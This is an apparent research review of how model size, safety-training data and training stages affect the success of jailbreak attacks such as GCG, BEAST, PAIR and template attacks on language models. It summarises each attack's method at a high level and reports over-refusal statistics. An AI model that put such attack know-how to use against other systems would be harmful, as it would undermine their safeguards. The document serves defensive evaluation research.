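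An attack succeeded if it caused a model to misclassify an example the model had classified correctly without the attack. This separates robustness from ability better than most jailbreak tests do. Without an attack, even the smallest Pythia model classified spam with at least 98% accuracy.

All three attacks add tokens to the end of the prompt:

- *RandomToken* tries ten random tokens at a time until one set works or the budget runs out.
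- *GCG* (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten tokens and improves them one at a time, using the model's internal gradients to find promising replacements.
- *BEAST* builds a string of 25 tokens step by step, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

Howe and colleagues ran each classification test with at least three random seeds. They adjusted the attack strength for each task to keep ASRs from clustering near 0% or 100%. They did not repeat pretraining for each seed, because each model size comes from one released base model.

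Size had no consistent effect on robustness. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were not visibly more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful. The Pythia results are close to a direct estimate of the effect of size under a fixed training recipe, and they show that this effect depends on the task. However, a fooled spam classifier has not complied with a harmful request, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

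For a closer test, Howe and colleagues used GCG on the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They took harmful questions from StrongREJECT and had GPT-4o judge whether the model had answered. This time, ASR fell with each increase in model size.

Before the attack, the 0.5B model refused 56% of the questions and the 14B model refused 98%. The researchers attacked each model only on questions it had refused, so the 14B model was tested on nearly the whole list, including many questions that the 0.5B model had answered without an attack. That probably made the 14B model's test harder, so this selection is unlikely to explain its lower ASR.

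They attribute the difference to safety training, arguing that larger models learn more from each example of it. This is plausible, but the Instruct models also differed from the classifiers in writing free text instead of choosing a label, and in having a judge decide whether the attack had worked. Alibaba may also have given the larger models more or better safety data, in which case the trend is a usual-recipe effect.

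What the families hold constant limits what each can show:

| Family | Same at every size | Different or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Pretraining text, number of tokens, a consistent architecture and training method | Tokens per parameter |
| Qwen2.5 base | Developer and generation | The pretraining text, which Alibaba has not released |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Developer and generation | The above, plus the amount and kind of post-training at each size |

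The Pythia models are better for studying the effect of size, but they have no safety training to test. The Qwen2.5 Instruct models do, though outsiders can't confirm that it was equal across sizes.

Howe and colleagues also measured the attacker's effort. Larger Pythia models usually took more attack steps to reach a given ASR, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number. To compare sizes fairly, they divided the computation used in an attack by the computation used to pretrain the model. An attack of k steps on a model with n parameters takes roughly c·k·n operations, where c is a constant, and pretraining on D tokens takes about 6·n·D. The ratio is c·k / 6D, so n cancels, and a larger model does not score as more robust just because each attack step takes more computation. For Pythia, where D is the same at every size, the measure amounts to counting attack steps.

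### Does a larger model learn more from safety training?

In a second set of experiments, Howe and colleagues used adversarial training to make the classifiers withstand attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut ASR from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

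Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR but more computation. The computation needed to train on one example is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model 100 times larger saves computation only if it needs less than a hundredth of the examples. The larger models did not reduce the number of examples by that much. Giving every size "the same safety training" therefore favours the larger model if "the same" means equal numbers of examples, and the smaller one if it means equal computation. The examples also differed between models, even when their number was equal, because the researchers optimised the attacks against each model separately.

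Another of their findings fits less well with their account of the Qwen2.5 Instruct models. Large models that started with a lead kept it during adversarial training but did not extend it. If safety training works the same way, it would preserve an existing size trend without creating a new one.

Larger models did adapt better to one kind of change in the attack. The researchers trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of the prompt, then moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the start of the prompt, no model size was reliably protected. However, training on random strings helped small models more than large ones against GCG.

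Howe and colleagues also asked whether defenders can keep up with attackers. On the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training raised the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate by less than a factor of two at every Pythia size, so an attacker could keep pace without doubling their own computation. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking very large models might eventually take more computation than defending them, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

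### Why HarmBench and later work disagree

*HarmBench* found no size trend within model families, which contradicted the impression from a 2022 experiment by Ganguli and colleagues that larger models are harder to attack. The *HarmBench* comparison covered four attack methods. Its judge counted any clear attempt at a harmful task as a successful attack, even if the result didn't work, so incompetence did little to make weak models look harder to jailbreak.

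The researchers scored requests to reproduce copyrighted text differently, counting an attack as successful only if the response contained the text itself. ASR on these requests rose in the largest models. The researchers suspect that the smaller ones couldn't recite the text. The scoring rule alone may therefore create a size trend.

Pal found that ASR fell steeply with size within Llama, as it did within Qwen2.5. Llama's ASR dropped from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B. Pal suggests several reasons for the disagreement with *HarmBench*: most of the small models were below 7B, the attacks were fixed templates, sampling settings differed between models, and the Llama ladder mixed two generations. Judge error is a less likely reason. When Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the successes, the small models other than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for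 the large group.

Much of this gap existed before any jailbreak. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 11.8% of plain harmful requests and the 72B model with 1.8%. The templates multiplied the odds of compliance by about 18 for the 0.5B model and 8 for the 72B model. Across all twelve models, this factor ranged from 6 to 18, and the average difference in it between small and large models nearly disappeared after a correction for plausible judge errors. In these data, the larger models' advantage is mostly that they refuse plain harmful requests more often. There is only weak evidence that they are better at resisting the jailbreak itself.

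### Mid-sized models in JailBound

*JailBound* reports a third pattern, in which mid-sized models are the easiest to jailbreak. Its attacks start from generated jailbreak prompts and improve them with 200 steps of gradient-based search. The most successful version of this search, run on each model separately, had an ASR of 28% on Qwen3.5 0.8B, 52% on 4B, 72% on 9B, 45% on 27B and 33% on 35B. On Gemma 3, ASR rose from 24% at 1B to 65% at 12B, then fell to 37% at 27B.

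The researchers also optimised attacks on Qwen2.5 14B and sent the resulting prompts to other models. For Qwen2.5, the two tests give quite different results. The table shows the more successful of two search variants in each test.

| Qwen2.5 size | ASR, attacks optimised on the same model | ASR, attacks transferred from 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| 1.5B | 19.8% | 59.1% |
| 3B | 51.2% | 45.5% |
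| 7B | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| 14B | 71.6% | – |
| 32B | 26.4% | 64.6% |

The 32B model looks robust in the first test but is the easiest to jailbreak in the second. An attack designed for a model ought to work at least as well as one designed for another model, so the search on the 32B model must have missed many prompts that would have worked. Its ASR of 26% therefore reflects the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the model. If an attacker used whichever method worked better, the 32B model's ASR would be only 7 points below the 14B model's, which is within sampling error with 169 attacks per model.

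The same thing happens in the other two families. From 9B to 27B in Qwen3.5, ASR falls by 27 points when the attacks are optimised on each model, but by only 5 points when they come from Qwen2.5 14B. From 12B to 27B in Gemma 3, the corresponding falls are 28 and 6 points. One likely reason is that every model got the same 200 optimisation steps, and larger models may need more, as they usually did in Pythia. The rise in ASR from small to middle sizes may have a separate cause. *JailBound* hypothesises that a model needs some capacity to understand a complex attack, but did not test this.

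### What lies behind DeepSeek's upward trend

Wu and colleagues found that GCG's ASR rose with size among DeepSeek's distilled models. They suggest that more parameters may make misalignment worse. The five sizes match DeepSeek's published distillations of R1, which used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and no later reinforcement learning.

| Size | Starting model | Plain requests | GCG | H-CoT |
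|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 35.5% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 51.7% |

(H-CoT is an attack that inserts imitation reasoning into the prompt.)

The five sizes consist of two comparable pairs and a single Llama model. The 1.5B and 7B models were both built on models specialised in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B models were both built on general ones. GCG's success rate rises with size within each pair, by 10 and 19 points respectively, and the dip at 14B coincides with a change of starting model. The upward trend therefore holds when the type of starting model stays the same, but two pairs are much weaker evidence than five comparable sizes would be.

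The result also depends heavily on the attack. From 14B to 32B, no other attack gained more than 6 points, and compliance with plain requests fell slightly. The published tables also probably contain an error, since the five figures for an attack called TAP are identical to those for a transferred version of GCG. These models complied with at least a third of plain harmful requests at every size. At most, the result shows that larger models can be easier to attack when they have little safety training.

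### How a size ladder goes wrong

Five problems recur in these studies, and each leaves signs that a reader can look for.

| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Small models distilled from large ones | ASR changes little with size, and small models refuse in the larger model's words |
| Unequal token counts or safety data | Training documents list different amounts by size, or the trend breaks where the recipe changes |
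| Saturated ASR | Several sizes score near 0% or 100% |
| Only three or four sizes | Removing one model changes the direction of the trend |
| One type of attack | A second attack puts the sizes in a different order |

Distillation can pass a large model's behavior on to a small one and so hide an effect of size. Howe and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why Qwen2.5 sizes differed less than Pythia sizes, since larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training text. Pal's comparison of Llama sizes has a related weakness, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down a larger model and training them on the outputs of larger ones, but did neither for the 70B model.

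The number of training tokens often rises with model size too. Google trained Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens at 1B, 4 trillion at 4B, 12 trillion at 12B and 14 trillion at 27B. Any trend across these models therefore reflects the combined effect of parameter count and the training changes that accompany it. Developers publish much less about how safety data varies with size, and without that information a researcher shouldn't claim to have held safety data constant.

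When an attack breaks every model, ASR can't show which models are harder to break, but the effort required can. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an attack that keeps adapting its search eventually broke all 40 models it was tried on, so every ASR was 100%. But the average number of search rounds rose from about 2 for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 56 for the 32B model. Size was not the only influence, since the hardest model to break was OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B, at 65 rounds.

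With few sizes, chance alone often produces a tidy trend. If size had no effect and ASRs differed at random, ASR would still rise or fall steadily with size across three models one time in three. For four models the chance is 1 in 12, and for ten, as in Pythia, it is less than 1 in a million. Chance can also put the peak at a middle size. *JailBound* tested six Qwen2.5 models and five from each of the other two families. The chance that the weakest model in each family would fall between the smallest and the largest is 4/6 × 3/5 × 3/5, or 24%. The smooth rise and fall within Qwen3.5 and Gemma is harder to attribute to chance, since only 14 of the 120 possible orders of five models have that shape.

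The order of models by size can depend on which parameters are counted. Qwen3.5 35B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token. It is the largest model in its family by total parameters but the second smallest by active parameters, and its attack success rate of 33% is close to the 0.8B model's 28%. A study that includes such models should report its trend under both counts.

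The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that moving from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B raised the computation needed for GCG about 20-fold, but only 2.7-fold for templates. A comparison across sizes should therefore include at least one fixed template, one attack optimised on each model and one transferred from another model, with enough steps for the largest model's ASR to stop rising.

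## Changing safety training on a fixed base model

To measure what safety training contributes, a researcher can take one base model, train several copies of it with different safety data, and attack them all. The copies share their parameter count, architecture and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference in attack success rate. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as "more safety training".

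### What investment in safety training could mean

A company could invest in at least four things.

| Investment | What it buys | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Harmful requests paired with good answers | A rough total, if anything |
| Computation | More training on those examples | Almost nothing |
| Red-teaming labour | Hours that people spend finding new jailbreaks to train against | That the work took place |
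| Method | A better way to learn from the same examples | The method's name, sometimes a paper |

The labour that goes into safety training data and the number of examples can vary independently. A team might spend a month of expert labour on 500 examples, or have a model generate 100,000 in a day. Companies treat post-training data as a trade secret, and attackers could also use a full account of it to find which requests it leaves out. Much of the spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on helpfulness, since the same staff and training runs often serve both. Outsiders therefore tend to infer a company's investment in safety from how well its models resist attack, so explaining the resistance by the investment is circular.

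Even an exact count of training examples would not fully explain differences in ASR, because how the examples are used also matters. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 4B base model on the same set of reasoning examples in two ways. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the examples gave an average ASR of 22.8% across seven benchmarks, no better than a standard fine-tuning mix. ASR was 7.5% when they used the examples in an earlier stage that works like continued pretraining, which they call mid-training. Mid-training teaches the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, so timing may not be the only reason for the gap.

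A study therefore has to state its data and its method. With the base model and method fixed, let Y(G, S) be the ASR after training on general data G and safety data S. The effect of the safety data is

E[Y(G, S)] − E[Y(G, ∅)]

where ∅ means no safety data and E averages over attacks and repeated training runs.

### Leaving the safety data out

The most direct design trains the base model once with the safety data and once without. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published post-training recipe, tested the effect of removing the safety datasets from the fine-tuning mix. The safety average fell, while most other skills stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that the safety data mattered in that recipe and that the drop didn't come from a general loss of ability.

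Removing data also makes the training set smaller. A researcher can fill the gap with extra general examples G′, but this estimates something else:

removal: E[Y(G, S)] − E[Y(G, ∅)]

replacement: E[Y(G, S)] − E[Y(G + G′, ∅)]

The replacement data can change ASR even if it looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data by how closely the change each would make to a small model resembled the change made by unsafe answers. They removed the top-scoring 20%, which included many simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, and trained three small models on the rest, with three random seeds each. Under GCG, the gradient-based search for an adversarial string, ASR fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% for Olmo 2 1B.

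Reddy and colleagues also trained models on data from which they had removed 20% at random. The targeted removal gave lower ASRs, so having less data does not explain the improvement. But a filter based on similarity to unsafe answers probably removes few refusals, and Tülu 3's data contains many. If it removed none, their share of the remaining data would rise by a quarter, whereas random removal leaves that share unchanged. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a higher proportion of safety data.

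General data can contain refusals, so removing the datasets labelled "safety" may not remove all the safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) avoided this by starting from a general mix without refusals and adding different amounts of its safety dataset, WildJailbreak.

The apparent benefit of safety data depends heavily on which model is the baseline for "no safety training". Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on general data alone and on an equal mix of general and safety data, once with answers the model itself had written and once with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

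| Training after pretraining | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 34.1% | 25.4% |
| General only, model's own answers | 26.3% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| General and safety, model's own answers | 17.2% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| General only, Claude's answers | 37.3% | 29.1% | 20.4% |
| General and safety, Claude's answers | 17.2% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

The 4B model trained on its own answers has an ASR of 10.8%, which is 23 points below that of the raw base model but only 3 points below that of the model trained on general data alone. The second comparison isolates the effect of safety data, while the first also includes everything else the model learned in becoming an assistant. Even the models trained only on general data may have had some safety training, since all the answers followed a template that has the model consider the user's intent and the consequences of answering.

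The effect of the safety data also varies across the table, from a 20-point fall in ASR (1.7B, Claude's answers) to a 1-point rise (8B, the model's own answers). The table gives one result for each combination, so some of this variation may be chance.

### Giving the model graded doses

In a dose-response experiment, researchers train copies of the base model on different amounts of safety data, which can show where extra data stops helping. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports such an experiment, in which the chat model generally responded more safely to unsafe prompts as its reinforcement learning used more safety data. In one example, the model learned to refuse a request for offensive content once training used half of the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than a 70B model to be comparably safe, which gives developers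 a reason to use different proportions for different model sizes.

In the clearest recent example, Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of mid-training data for Qwen3 4B fixed and varied the share of unsafe prompts, each of which was paired with reasoning that led to a refusal or a safe alternative. They also measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

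| Unsafe share | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused | Average on three ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8% | 81.0% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 4.6% | 20.0% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 2.1% | 12.0% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 25%. Going from 25% to 75% lowers ASR on HarmBench by only 2.5 points but raises refusals of harmless requests by 25 points. The small rise in ASR on WildJailbreak between 25% and 50% is within sampling error for 300 prompts.

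The ASR of zero in the last row reflects over-refusal as much as resistance. The model's ability scores also collapsed, though refusals may not be the only reason. The total amount of training data was fixed, so a model trained entirely on unsafe prompts saw no general data at this stage.

These doses leave a gap between 0% and 25%, where ASR falls fastest. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a low ASR for a 7B reasoning model after training on as few as 50 safety examples, which suggests that very small doses can be enough. However, that model had lost some of its earlier safety during reasoning training, so the examples may have restored old refusals instead of teaching new ones. The smallest useful dose for a base model could be larger. It makes sense to space doses by multiples, as *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) did with sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples.

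More safety data can also make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into maths training for two chat models. The models became less safe as the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset grew. With another dataset, Aegis, a few examples cut ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that BeaverTails was noisy and that Aegis covered too few kinds of harm. Neither explanation has direct support yet, but the results show that the effect of adding more data from one dataset may not hold for safety data in general.

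### Changing the kind of data while keeping the requests

A researcher can also keep the harmful requests the same and change the answers the model learns from. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B, replacing ordinary safety examples with ones in which the model reflects on the request before answering. As the share of these examples rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, the model refused fewer harmless requests, and its safety stayed level. Over-refusal therefore depends on more than the amount of safety data.

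In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked whether it matters if a model's safety data comes from an older model. Companies often reuse such data, which may reflect outdated rules or the older model's weaker abilities. The researchers took finished chat models and collected between 830 and 1,330 cases in which a model refused a plain harmful request but answered the same request inside a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak as it had to the plain request. The model supplies its own answers, so this data is always up to date. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers from the previous generation of models.

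| Model | Training | ASR, ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 98.1% |
| | Stale | 3.9% | 81.9% |
| | Fresh | 33.7% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| | Stale | 6.1% | 69.9% |
| | Fresh | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| | Stale | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| | Fresh | 2.9% | 73.1% |

Stale data gave the lower ASR for both Gemma models, and fresh data gave the lower ASR for Gemini. But in every case, the version with the lower ASR also answered fewer harmless requests. The two kinds of data may only have left the models at different points on the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, using a score that combined safety and helpfulness, which could have produced such differences. A fairer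 test would compare the ASR of versions that answer harmless requests at the same rate.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models trained on stale data scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower. Irpan and colleagues call the overall evidence for fresh data mixed, which seems right. Fresh data does have an advantage when a company changes its rules, because if the model already follows the new rules on plain requests, its new answers will reflect them.

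### Comparing the stages of one pipeline

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so outsiders can compare stages without training anything. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for Tülu 3 8B, as part of a study of ten models. They used requests from two benchmarks, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and repeated each attack with ten random seeds. They ran three attacks for up to ten steps per request:

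- GCG
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure
- JailBroken, which picks at random from eight templates, including role-play and encoded text

Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and has three training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

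| Checkpoint | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Templates, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% | 88% |

(The first three columns show ASR on HarmBench.)

The model was most resistant after SFT, the first stage, and the later stages undid much of the gain. After the last stage, the template attack needed only half as much computation to break half of the requests as it had after SFT. The pattern is almost the same on both benchmarks, although they share some requests. Most HarmBench figures have a margin of error of only about two points, but the ten seeds repeat the attack and not the training, so they don't measure how much a second training run of Tülu 3 would differ.

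This comparison measures the effect of whole training stages, none of which changes only the safety data. SFT teaches the base model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse all at once, so the 50-point fall under the template attack includes much more than the effect of safety examples. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, general data alone brought Qwen3 4B most of the way from its base ASR to its final one, at least with the model's own answers. The judge may also widen the gap. It was instructed to pass a response only if the model refused or answered a clearly harmless version of the request, so it may have counted a base model's rambling as a successful attack.

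DPO and RLVR each change the training objective, the prompts and the settings. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference data that contains few attacks, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards do not encourage careful refusal. Alternatively, RLVR may have made the model more obedient, since Tülu 3's RLVR stage also rewarded it for following exact instructions. Many jailbreak templates consist of instructions about how to answer, so this could explain why ASR rose by 23 points under the template attack in that stage, but by only 2 points under GCG and 4 under PAIR. Repeating the stage without the instruction-following prompts would test this explanation.

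Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning data. They trained Qwen3 4B with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, using either a balance of general and safety prompts or general prompts only. Leaving out the safety prompts and their rewards made the final safety score 13.2 points lower, but only 1.4 points lower for a copy that had first gone through safety mid-training. This shows far more directly than the Tülu 3 checkpoints that a stage without safety data can leave a model less safe, and that earlier training affects how much.

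Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3 4B with SafeRL, a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. On HarmBench, ASR fell from 98% to 75% under PAIR and from 86% to 83% under templates, but rose from 36% to 67% under GCG. Results on JailbreakBench were similar, except that the template ASR rose slightly, from 83% to 84%. On both benchmarks, templates needed slightly more computation to break half of the requests against SafeRL.

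Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to SafeRL having trained on attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of characters. That would explain why safety training failed to help against GCG, but not why ASR nearly doubled. The extra training may have changed how the model opens its answers, which would matter because GCG searches for a string that makes the model start with "Sure, here is". SafeRL's protection also varied by type of request. With templates on HarmBench, breaking half of the harassment requests took about five times as much computation as breaking half of the cybercrime requests.

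The study's other two parts provide less evidence about safety training. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, ASR fell from 99% to 73% under GCG but only from 99% to 94% under templates. In the transfer test, GCG strings optimised on another model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests on Qwen3 8B. The paper lists the source model as Tülu 3 8B in its methods but Qwen2.5 0.5B in its results, so it is unclear how closely related the source and target were.

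### Removing refusals from a finished model

The weakest design starts with a finished model and suppresses its refusals, either through a little extra training or by altering the internal signals that lead to them. This takes little compute and needs no access to the original data. For several reasons, though, the resulting model is not the same as the one that would have existed without safety training.

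Safety training teaches more than refusal. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes played along with a jailbreak's role-play but gave no useful help. A procedure that targets refusals could leave such evasions in place, which would lead researchers to underestimate the effect of safety training.

The procedure could also remove resistance that did not come from safety data. A model trained only on general data still resists some harmful requests, as the Qwen3 results show. Suppose a model has an ASR of 10% with safety data, would have had 30% without it, and reaches 95% after someone removes its refusals. Safety data lowered the ASR by 20 points, but the estimate from the removal experiment would be 85.

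Finally, removal can damage other abilities, and it can't undo early safety training's influence on what the model learned afterwards. The design is more useful for measuring how much harm a model could do if it didn't refuse. For example, running it on a small and a large model would help show whether the small one resists attacks or just can't give competent help.

### What the base model has already learned

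A base model's pretraining text can affect its later safety. Developers can filter that text, and two studies suggest that filtering has a different effect from teaching the model to refuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and it was hard to put back. Such a model can have a low ASR on biological requests without refusing any of them, if the judge checks for usable help. Filtering out generally harmful or toxic text does not seem to give the same lasting protection against models trying to comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier observations that training on harmful text sometimes led to safer models, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

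Filtering pretraining data can also change how well later safety training works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed material in one subject area from pretraining, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The filtered models learned this distinction substantially better than an unfiltered baseline. Filtering only towards the end of pretraining was much less effective than filtering throughout. The models were small (the largest in the timing experiment had 521 million parameters), so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

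Safety data used before fine-tuning complicates the leave-out design in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on an existing safety pretraining dataset and another on their own mid-training data, then fine-tuned both with and without safety examples. Leaving the examples out raised ASR from 5.0% to 15.9% for the first copy, but only from 3.4% to 5.1% for the second. The second copy had already learned most of what the examples teach, so its result alone could make them seem unimportant. Researchers should therefore report what is known about safety-related text in the base model's training, and describe their baseline as "no safety data in fine-tuning" if that is all they can guarantee.

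### When the test resembles the training data

Safety training can look effective simply because the test resembles the training data. The most obvious case is leakage, where the same prompts appear in both. Many safety datasets share prompts, so a researcher should search for near-copies as well as exact matches.

Removing duplicates isn't enough, because different prompts from the same source share a style. Zhao and colleagues kept their test prompts out of the training data and also left WildJailbreak and BeaverTails out of their main averages, because the training data included other prompts from those datasets. Their fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3 4B shows how much it matters when training and test prompts share a source.

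| Test | Standard fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the mid-training examples |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 73.3% | 3.3% |
| JailbreakHub | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| HarmBench | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| Average of all nine tests | 27.9% | 20.1% |
| Average without WildJailbreak and BeaverTails | 22.8% | 22.8% |

The training seems to have nearly eliminated successful attacks on WildJailbreak, but ASR rose slightly on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks written by people. The average of all nine tests suggests a clear improvement, but that improvement disappears when the two familiar sources are left out. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar pattern after swapping one safety dataset for another. Almost all of the change in which prompts succeeded was on WildJailbreak.

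Training on a wider range of attacks may help a model resist unfamiliar ones. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* compared a model trained only on WildJailbreak prompts with one that also saw three other types of attack. The second model was better at resisting TAP and ReNeLLM, two attacks that neither model had seen. However, it also had more training examples (80,000 against 63,000), and TAP is an extension of PAIR, one of the three added types. The improvement may come partly from the extra data and partly from TAP's similarity to PAIR.

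A convincing test would exclude entire sources and types of attack from training, including close variants of the attacks used in the test. It would also include at least one attack optimised separately against each trained copy, since a fixed list of old jailbreaks can't test whether an adaptive attacker would still succeed.

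## How many training runs a comparison needs

A researcher who trains one model with extra safety data and one without has a single observation of each condition, however many prompts the two models answer. Repeating a training run with the same recipe gives a different model because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The gap between the two models therefore combines the effect of the safety data with random variation between runs.

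*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one set of trained weights from claims about the procedure that produced them. A customer choosing between two finished models needs only the first kind, so testing one checkpoint of each is enough. But the claim that more parameters or better safety data would lower attack success rates is about a procedure, and supporting it takes several training runs. Sellam and colleagues trained the small language model BERT 25 times so that others could test claims about training procedures.

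### What an interval over prompts leaves out

Most published confidence intervals for an ASR show how far it might move if the tester drew other prompts from the same population. For a fixed model tested on m prompts, the standard error is

√(v / m)

where v is the variance of the success rate between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval because both models tend to find the same questions hard. This is good advice for comparing two checkpoints. But the weights stay fixed throughout, so neither interval shows what a retrained model would score.

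*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from a test of ability. The researchers repeated the same fine-tuning, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error was 3.4 points, but the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect. Adding more questions would have narrowed the margin of error but not reduced the differences between the runs themselves.

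### The same training, different weaknesses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026), measures this variation for jailbreaks. It uses 75 public base models from DataDecide, each with 1 billion parameters. They come from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. The training followed Tülu 3's fine-tuning and preference stages but left out reinforcement learning.

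Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. This gave every model a non-refusal rate on every prompt, which differs slightly from an attack success rate (ASR) because a response can avoid refusing and still be harmless. To find out whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, Chang and colleagues correlated their non-refusal rates across the prompts.

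Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues removed this noise with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. To estimate a model's reliability, they split its 20 responses to each prompt into two halves and correlated the rates from each half. If that correlation is h, the reliability with all 20 responses is

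ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

In one recipe, for example, models from the same pretraining run had an average observed correlation of 0.930. Their reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945, or about 0.984. The averages over all 25 recipes were:

| What two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| A pretraining run, and so a data recipe | 0.984 |
| Only a data recipe | 0.811 |
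| Neither | 0.779 |

Pairing models from different runs instead of the same run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested one recipe at 150 and 300 million parameters, and models from the same run were again more alike than models from different runs.

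Even models from different runs and different recipes correlate at 0.779, because nearly all models refuse certain prompts and comply with others. Chang and colleagues removed this shared pattern using 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. They subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty. The remaining variation correlated at 0.946 within a run but only 0.421 between runs of the same recipe.

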